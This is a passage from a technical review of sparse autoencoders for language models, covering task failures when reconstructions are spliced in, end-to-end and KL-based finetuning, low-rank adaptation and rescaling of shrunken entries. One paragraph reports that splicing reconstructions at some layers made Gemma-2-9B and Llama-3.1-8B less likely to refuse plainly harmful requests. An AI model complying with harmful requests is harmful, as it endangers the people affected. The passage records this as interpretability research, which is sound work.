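Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, found the sharpest contrast between a good loss score and a failed task. They used a large set of captioned images to train SAEs at five middle layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a model that answers questions about images. On held-out captions, the SAEs' loss recovered was fairly competitive with that of SAEs for text-only models. They then tested the model on three multiple-choice benchmarks about images. Accuracy fell slightly when they spliced in reconstructions only at the image tokens. When they did so at every token, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model failed to give a coherent response.

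Rajaram and colleagues suspect that the model failed to follow instructions because the training data had few that were more complex than a request for a caption. The SAEs were also extremely sparse, with about five active directions per token. That may be enough to continue a caption but not to keep track of a question, four possible answers and the required format. In either case, the model retained most of what it needed from the image but lost its ability to follow the text instructions. Loss measured on captions could not show this.

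No one seems to have published before-and-after scores for text-only models on a standard test of instruction following. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) found that splicing in reconstructions at some layers made Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B less likely to refuse plainly harmful requests, while doing so at intermediate layers had little effect on refusals.

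### Missing from the dictionary or unreadable to later layers

A spliced model can fail at a task because the reconstruction has lost information the task requires, or because the later layers can't use that information in its reconstructed form. Fixing the first problem requires adding directions to the dictionary, but correcting the distortion might be enough to fix the second.

A reconstruction can preserve information in a form the model can't use. As an extreme example, suppose the first number in an activation records whether the subject is plural, the second records whether the sentence is in the past tense, and a reconstruction swaps the two. A new readout trained on the reconstructions would read the plural from the second number and lose nothing. The model's later layers would still read it from the first, so the verb form would depend on the tense instead of on whether the subject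 is plural. Deshpande proves that a rotation of this kind leaves the readout measure at zero distortion, and therefore kept squared error in the training loss as well. Real SAEs don't swap coordinates, but they can shrink a signal, change its direction or mix it with others.

If a new readout can recover the plural from the original activations but not from the reconstructions, the information is gone, at least in linear form. If it succeeds on both and the spliced model still picks the wrong verb, the later layers are failing to use the information. Adding the reconstruction error back would not distinguish the two cases, because it would correct the verb in both.

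Adapting the later layers to the reconstructions gives a rough test of whether the lost knowledge is still present in them. *Low-Rank Adapting Models* reports that this adaptation raised Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score with the SAE spliced in from 64.2% to 65.7%, regaining about a quarter of the loss without changing the SAE. Without the SAE, the adapted model scored 68.8%, below the original model's 70.0%, so the adaptation did not simply make the model better at exams. Some of the lost knowledge must therefore have been present in the reconstructions. The remaining three quarters could be missing from them or could need more training to recover.

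Refusal may be missing from some SAEs' reconstructions. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an SAE trained on chat data captured a refusal direction, but one trained on the Pile did not. The Pile contains few refusals, so representing them does little to reduce the training loss of an SAE trained on it.

A direction's absence from an SAE's dictionary is harder to interpret when nobody knows whether the model has that direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) looks for directions that distinguish a model's refusals from its wrong answers. The dictionary contained several for the style of a refusal, such as polite or apologetic wording, but none that marked confabulation, where the model makes up an answer. The SAE may have missed that direction, or the model may not have one, in which case a splice would lose nothing.

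Finding a direction whose label suggests reasoning doesn't show that the model can still reason when it runs on reconstructions, either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that directions that activate on reasoning text may be responding to its wording rather than to any reasoning in the model. A dictionary could contain dozens of these directions and still lose whatever the model uses to reason.

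### Uses that tolerate the losses

Many uses of SAEs don't require the model to run on reconstructions. A classifier can take the active directions as input while the model runs on its original activations, and it needs only the directions relevant to its task. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs for a base model with SAEs for a fine-tuned version in detecting machine-written text. The base model's SAEs had much larger reconstruction errors and used more directions, but were far better at detection. Differences between the models could account for some of this gap, but better reconstruction did not predict better detection in this comparison.

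Researchers can also study what individual directions do without removing the SAE's reconstruction error. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active directions on each prompt, removed various subsets of them and left the rest of the activation, including the error, unchanged. They then checked how well the directions' separate effects added up to their joint effect. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, simple addition left about 2% of the variation in the model's behavior unexplained, compared with 12% for randomly rotated versions of the same directions. The SAE's directions did better than the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and behavior.

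The result from Ma and colleagues is good evidence that an SAE can divide part of an activation into meaningful pieces even if it misses other parts. Their experiment deliberately held the missed parts constant, so it can't show anything about them.

Some interventions damage the model's capabilities even when the reconstruction error is kept in place. When O'Brien and colleagues fixed one refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini at a high value, with the error added back, the model's MMLU score fell from 68.8% to 36.0% and its GSM8K score fell from 82.5% to 35.6%. The model refused none of the benchmark questions, so the direction must have affected more than refusal. The damage was many times what the unsteered splice caused.

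The defense of SAEs therefore holds for uses that someone has tested directly, such as a detector that performs well on new text. It is weaker when a researcher wants to explain how a model performs a task, because the explanation can only include what the dictionary captured. An SAE whose reconstructions cut Llama's success at programming from 68% to 20% might still be a good detector of code in a prompt. But an explanation of Llama's programming that uses only that SAE's directions leaves out or distorts something the model needs to write most of its working programs.

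## Reducing the loss of an already trained dictionary

A short round of extra training can remove between a fifth and a half of the loss that an SAE's reconstructions add, using a small fraction of the compute needed to train the SAE. Researchers adjust either the SAE or the language model to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original's. The main worry is that this might improve the predictions by changing what the dictionary's directions do, without making them describe the activations any better.

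### Training on the output from the start

The idea comes from Braun and colleagues, who trained end-to-end SAEs inside the language model instead of on activations alone, as is usual. Each training step replaces the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the later layers with their weights frozen, and passes the gradient of the KL divergence back through those layers to the SAE.

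Braun and colleagues tried two versions. The output-only version minimizes the KL divergence plus a sparsity penalty, with no term for squared error. The downstream version also penalizes changes to later activations:

KL + φ‖f‖₁ + β/(L − l) × the sum of ‖â(k) − a(k)‖² over later layers k.

Here a(k) is the original activation at layer k, â(k) is the activation at layer k after the splice at layer l, L is the number of layers, and φ and β are weights.

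They trained all three kinds of SAE on about 410 million tokens of web text. This table gives the loss added by SAEs of roughly similar sparsity at three layers of GPT-2 small, with L0 in parentheses.

| Layer | Ordinary | Output-only | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

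The end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but the extra computation doesn't explain their advantage. Doubling the ordinary SAEs' training data or enlarging their dictionaries by two thirds made no noticeable difference.

Some of the gain comes from leaving out information the model doesn't need. At layer 10, the downstream SAE reproduced the first principal component almost perfectly at the first position in a text (correlation 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (0.262). Braun and colleagues then replaced that component with its value from another text at every position except the first. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01 nats, less than for any other of the top 30 components. The ordinary SAE still reproduced the component faithfully and had a cluster of 593 directions pointing partly away from it, while the downstream SAE had two in the same region.

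### A different route to the same prediction

Many different activations can lead to the same output, and an output-only SAE's training doesn't favor the one the model would have computed. Suppose an activation represents "kitchen", and a later layer uses that to predict "cup". If the SAE's encoder can predict "cup" itself, the SAE could write "cup" into the residual stream and drop "kitchen". The prediction would be correct, but a researcher reading the active directions would conclude that the model had computed "cup" earlier than it did.

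The drift in later activations that worried Braun and colleagues is one sign that output-only SAEs do something like this. Another is that retraining with a different random seed produced quite different directions, so many dictionaries must be able to give nearly the same output. The reconstructions were also very short. At layer 6, they averaged 31% of the original activations' length at positions after the first, compared with 92% for the ordinary SAE. Later layers can still use such short vectors because GPT-2 normalizes their inputs. But these layers add outputs of roughly the usual size to a stream a third as long as usual, so each addition has about three times its normal weight.

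The downstream version mostly fixed the drift and the variation between seeds. Its errors in later layers were close to the ordinary SAE's, and its directions were similar across seeds. Its reconstructions were still short, at 56% of the original length.

The downstream SAE's directions were no harder to interpret than the ordinary SAE's, despite its better predictions. Braun and colleagues had one language model write an explanation of each direction and another use the explanation to predict where the direction was active, for about 200 directions per SAE. At equal L0, the two SAEs scored about the same. At equal added loss, the downstream SAE scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. They did not report this comparison for the output-only version, whose interpretability is most in doubt.

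### A short finetune after ordinary training

In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Adam Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error alone for 475 million tokens and added KL divergence only for the last 25 million. In his experiments, this finetuning removed 20% to 50% of the added loss, so an SAE that added 0.10 nats would add 0.05 to 0.08 afterwards.

Karvonen compared the short finetune with full end-to-end training, which uses the combined loss for all 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 directions, the short finetune did as well or better with 40, 80 or 160 active directions. With 20, it did worse and had not finished converging. With 160, even ordinary training without a finetune matched or slightly beat full end-to-end training.

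Unlike both of Braun and colleagues' versions, his end-to-end baseline penalizes squared error at the SAE's own layer and not at later ones. The result therefore shows that finetuning at the end of training can provide most of the combined loss's benefit, but not that it matches every kind of end-to-end SAE.

The finetune roughly halved the training time in this comparison, and it can save much more. Ordinary training can stop running the model at the SAE's layer, store and shuffle the activations, and reuse them for several SAEs. End-to-end training needs a full run of the original model, a full run of the model with the SAE spliced in, and a backward pass. Karvonen estimates that collecting activations for six SAEs at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much computation with end-to-end training.

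He also tried finetuning on KL divergence alone. The loss on held-out text was practically the same as with the combined objective, but squared error was much worse. Finetuning can therefore move an SAE's reconstructions far from the original activations without improving the language model's predictions, and keeping the squared-error term prevents some of this with almost no increase in loss.

Finetuning can also adapt a dictionary to unfamiliar text. *Domain-specific SAEs* compares finetuning a general SAE on text from one school or college subject with training a second SAE whose output is added to the general SAE's. Finetuning recovered slightly more of the loss at the same total L0.

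### Balancing squared error and KL divergence

Squared error and KL divergence can differ enormously in size. Karvonen saw ratios from 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and whether he had normalized the activations, so a fixed weight that suits one SAE may be useless for another. McDougall and colleagues use a generalized form of his solution to finetune a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs and transcoders:

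loss = (MSE + αβ × KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / KL.

MSE is the mean squared error, and β is the researcher's chosen weight for the KL term. Setting β to 1 gives Karvonen's version, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training. The training program recalculates α for each batch but treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. (A tiny number added to the denominator of α prevents division by zero.)

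For example, if MSE is 0.2, KL is 0.05 and β is 1, then α is 4 and the loss is

(0.2 + 4 × 0.05) / 2 = 0.2.

The gradient of the combined loss is half the gradient of MSE plus twice the gradient of KL, so KL gets four times the weight of MSE. A 10% reduction in KL (0.005) then counts as much as a 10% reduction in MSE (0.02). In general, β = 1 makes equal percentage changes in the two errors count equally. If KL falls to 0.025 while MSE stays at 0.2, α rises from 4 to 8 to maintain this balance.

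Treating α as a constant is essential. Otherwise α × KL would equal MSE, the KL divergence would cancel out, and the finetune would be the same as ordinary training. The loss equals MSE in either case, so a researcher has to track the KL divergence separately to see whether it is falling. Because the loss keeps its old scale, an existing sparsity penalty should still have about the right strength.

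L0 still drifted somewhat in Karvonen's ReLU SAEs. To correct this, he lowered the sparsity penalty by 0.1% at each step when L0 was below its target and raised it by 0.1% otherwise. Without this correction, an SAE could reduce the loss just by using more directions. TopK SAEs don't have this problem because they fix the number of active directions.

*ScopeSAE* uses a more conservative finetune that trains only the decoder and gives the KL divergence a fixed weight of 0.1. Because the encoder is frozen, the same directions are active on the same tokens with the same strengths, so L0 can't change and an explanation of when a direction is active stays correct. What the direction adds to the model's activations can change, so an explanation of its effects needs to be checked again.

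### Adapting the model to the SAE

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark, leaves the SAE alone and trains the language model. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds to a frozen weight matrix W the product AB of two much thinner matrices. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it contains only 32,000. The method works like this:

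1. Insert the trained SAE after its layer, and freeze both the SAE and the model's original weights.
2. Add adapters to the attention and MLP layers.
3. Run the same text through the original model and through the adapted model with the SAE in place.
4. Adjust only the adapters to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, and repeat.

Chen and colleagues trained adapters on 15 million tokens for a range of Gemma Scope SAEs and removed 30% to 55% of the added loss. The remaining added loss was 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The method worked better on larger models, perhaps because their SAEs initially added more loss.

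Adaptation was also much faster than end-to-end training. For an SAE in Gemma-2-2B, Chen and colleagues used adaptation to reach a spliced loss of 2.57 nats in 12 hours, compared with 243 hours for an output-only end-to-end SAE. On Llama-3.2-1B, adaptation took 70 hours to reach 2.70 nats and end-to-end training took 156, but the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss. Chen and colleagues did not tune the end-to-end learning rate, and those runs may not have converged, so the speed advantage could be smaller with better settings.

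Adaptation reduced the loss most when several SAEs were spliced into Llama-3.1-8B at once, from 3.55 nats to 2.45 with three SAEs and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. This could make it practical to trace a computation through several SAEs without adding back the reconstruction error at each one.

Although adaptation lowered the average loss, it raised the loss on 37% of tokens. Most of the overall gain came from modest improvements of about 0.01 to 1 nat each on the other tokens. Adaptation also restored 26% to 45% of the points that the three Gemma 2 models had lost on MMLU and HellaSwag because of the splice, though some of these differences are close to the sampling error.

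#### Which model the SAE then explains

Researchers usually want to explain a particular model, and adaptation changes that model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unacceptable for some uses, but argue that anyone who splices in an SAE is already studying an altered model, and that adaptation brings its predictions closer to the original's.

How much this matters depends on where the adapters are. If they are only after the SAE, the SAE still receives the original activations, so the active directions and L0 don't change. The dictionary describes what the model represents at that layer as well as it did before, but later layers use the reconstruction differently. Suppose the SAE keeps a direction for the word "girls" but drops the one for plural subjects. An adapter could learn to infer the plural from "girls" and restore the right verb. A researcher tracing the computation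 would then find a step that the original model doesn't perform there.

Adapters before the SAE change its input activations, which may make them easier for the dictionary to encode. Chen and colleagues used these adapters only with TopK SAEs, because with JumpReLU the adapted model could lower the loss by activating more directions, at the expense of sparsity.

After adaptation, activations in the layers following the SAE were slightly closer to the original model's than before. This is evidence against large changes in the computation, because reaching the same predictions in a very different way would probably have increased the distance, as happened with output-only SAEs. But closer activations don't guarantee that each layer computes them in the same way.

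### A simple error common to many SAEs

Finetuning the SAE and adapting the model seem to correct mostly the same error. For one SAE in Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen found that finetuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting the whole model, and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. Combining methods added very little, whereas if two methods each removed 40% of the loss independently, together they would remove 64%.

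The correction can also be very simple. Chen and colleagues got 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers by adapting just the first of them. Karvonen inserted a small linear correction after the SAE, of the form

x̂ + UVx̂,

where U and V are thin matrices, and got about 60% of the benefit of a full finetune. A rank-2 adapter on the SAE's own weights captured more than half.

The rank-2 result is the best evidence against the idea that finetuning works mainly by repurposing directions. A rank-2 change can move the decoder's directions only within the same two-dimensional plane, and it restricts the encoder's changes similarly, so it can't repurpose 65,000 directions independently. The rest of the gain from a full finetune could still come from more specific changes, and even a small change to the encoder can alter which directions are active on many tokens.

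It is less clear what the simple error is. For a fully trained decoder, it can't be only that ordinary training gives too little weight to sensitive directions. Given the entries f that the encoder produces, the decoder that minimizes squared error is the best linear predictor of every coordinate of the activation, so it is also the best linear decoder for the quadratic cost ½δᵀFδ for any F that is the same for every token. A linear correction after the SAE could then reduce the KL divergence only if F varies between tokens, if errors at different positions reinforce one another, if the errors are too large for the quadratic formula to be accurate, or if the decoder had not finished training. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities.

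### Do the directions get better?

If lower KL divergence came from better directions, finetuned SAEs should generally do better on tests of individual directions. Karvonen finetuned the SAEs from *SAEBench* for 15 million tokens and got mixed results on its tests. The ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing, which measures how well single directions identify a concept. They also improved on RAVEL, which tests whether changing one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, leaves other facts alone. But they got worse at removing a confounding trait from a classifier.

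The TopK SAEs changed less, and almost in the opposite way. They improved at removing confounding traits and at disrupting a classifier for one chosen class, but got worse on RAVEL and on a test of unlearning. The gains were not consistent, since scores on the two classifier tests fell modestly when Karvonen finetuned TopK SAEs that he had trained himself.

Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because they start with larger errors and shrunken entries. He also suspects that output training harms some scores because each batch contains neighboring tokens from the same text instead of shuffled activations. One finetuning test gives this explanation little support, since increasing the batch from 2 sequences to 32 made only a minor difference. A more faithful SAE might also score worse if the tests favor cleanly separated concepts and the model's computation is more entangled.

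In most of the SAEs he examined, finetuning changed the decoder more than the encoder. This suggests that finetuning tends to change what a direction adds to the reconstruction more than when the direction is active. Labels based on activating examples may therefore be more likely to remain accurate after finetuning than predictions about the effect of removing or strengthening the direction.

Adapting the model gives a cleaner comparison, because the dictionary is the same before and after. Chen and colleagues tested a TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with adapters on all layers:

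| Test | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a confounding trait (best setting) | 0.448 | 0.526 |
| Disrupting one chosen class (best setting) | 0.372 | 0.412 |
| Sparse probing with one direction | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| Feature absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |

The SAE hadn't changed, so the gains must come from the model becoming easier for that dictionary to describe. This helps someone who wants a model that is easier to monitor and is willing to deploy the adapted version, but it is no evidence that the dictionary describes the original model better.

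A stricter test for repurposed directions is to evaluate the dictionary under conditions other than those it was trained in. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* trains a set of transcoders on KL divergence under each of its three replacement tests, then evaluates every set under all three. This can expose transcoders that have learned to compensate for one another's errors. No one seems to have published a similar test for finetuned SAEs, such as replacing the later layers' adapters or splicing in a neighboring SAE that was not part of the finetune.

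### Rescaling shrunken entries

Some repairs target a known flaw and don't need the model's output. The L1 penalty makes an SAE's entries too small, by an amount that is easy to calculate for a single isolated direction. Let g be the correct entry, d the number of coordinates in the activation and c the weight of the penalty. The SAE chooses the entry a to minimize

(g − a)²/d + ca,

which gives a = g − cd/2. If cd/2 is 0.2, an entry of 5 becomes 4.8 and an entry of 0.5 becomes 0.3. The first loses 4% of its size and the second 40%.

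Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, finetuned SAEs for Pythia-70M to undo feature suppression. Adjusting a scale for the entries or finetuning the decoder brought the length of the reconstructions much closer to that of the original activations. Finetuning the encoder made far more directions active, which defeats the purpose of a sparse dictionary. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) similarly trains the decoder and a scale for each entry on squared error while keeping the encoder fixed.

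Other experiments measure how much shrinkage needs correcting. Gao and colleagues kept the set of active directions and the decoder fixed, then searched for the entries that minimized squared error. On average, these entries were larger than the originals for ReLU SAEs but not for TopK SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the test and finds that the correction raises an L1 SAE's entries by almost a quarter on average and closes 91% of its reconstruction gap. The TopK entries again showed no average shift, so rescaling mainly helps older SAEs.

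Uniform rescaling probably affects the loss less than it affects squared error. Gurnee's uniformly rescaled reconstructions did slightly more damage than the unscaled ones. The output-only SAEs are stronger evidence, because they added less loss than ordinary SAEs even though their reconstructions were a third of the normal length. Correcting each entry separately could help more, because it restores the proportions between directions. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests this on a one-layer model by freezing an ordinary SAE and learning a scale and a shift for each entry. This removed the shrinkage but accounted for only part of the advantage of Gated SAEs, which presumably also learn better directions or choose better which ones to activate.

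Choosing the active directions more carefully also helps a little. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder of Gemma Scope SAEs with a slower search that picks directions one at a time, keeping the decoder and L0 the same. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, and almost all of the reduction was in the linearly predictable part of the error. The encoder therefore seems to cause only a small part of the error, at least for these SAEs.

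### Predicting the error from earlier layers

An SAE's error at one layer may contain information that SAEs elsewhere in the model have captured. Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict the error of a residual stream SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from SAE reconstructions of the parts that add up to the stream there (the earlier stream, an attention output and an MLP output). These reconstructions explained between 6% and 10% of the error's variance.

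They did not run the model on the corrected reconstruction, so its effect on the loss is unknown. In their other experiments, restoring part of the error reduced the added loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so a correction that explains 10% of the error might lower the added loss from 0.10 nats to about 0.09. The correction makes the description less sparse, because it uses the active directions of additional SAEs. It may be most useful for tracing computations, because it would connect part of an otherwise unexplained error to known directions in earlier layers.

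Predicting the error from the original activation would recover much more, but it would also carry information past the dictionary that nobody has broken down into directions. Engels and colleagues suggest passing a small amount of this information through a narrow side channel. Delisle and Tan's bypass is such a channel and carries a single number, but it requires retraining the SAE.

*ReSAE* (2026) builds the prediction from earlier layers into training, for models with several SAEs. The SAE at the first chosen layer works as usual. For the next one, a fitted linear map first predicts the activation h₂ from the first reconstruction ĥ₁, and the second SAE encodes only what the prediction misses. The reconstruction is

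ĥ₂ = Aĥ₁ + c + r̂,

where A and c define the map and r̂ is the second SAE's output. Suppose the first splice makes an error δ₁, and the layers in between turn it into a change of Aδ₁ in the later activation. The prediction changes by Aδ₁ as well, so the two cancel when the method subtracts one from the other. The second SAE then receives the same input as it would have without the first error, and has no reason to make new mistakes because of it. The original error still reaches later layers through Aĥ₁, so the method can stop errors from multiplying but can't remove the ones already made.
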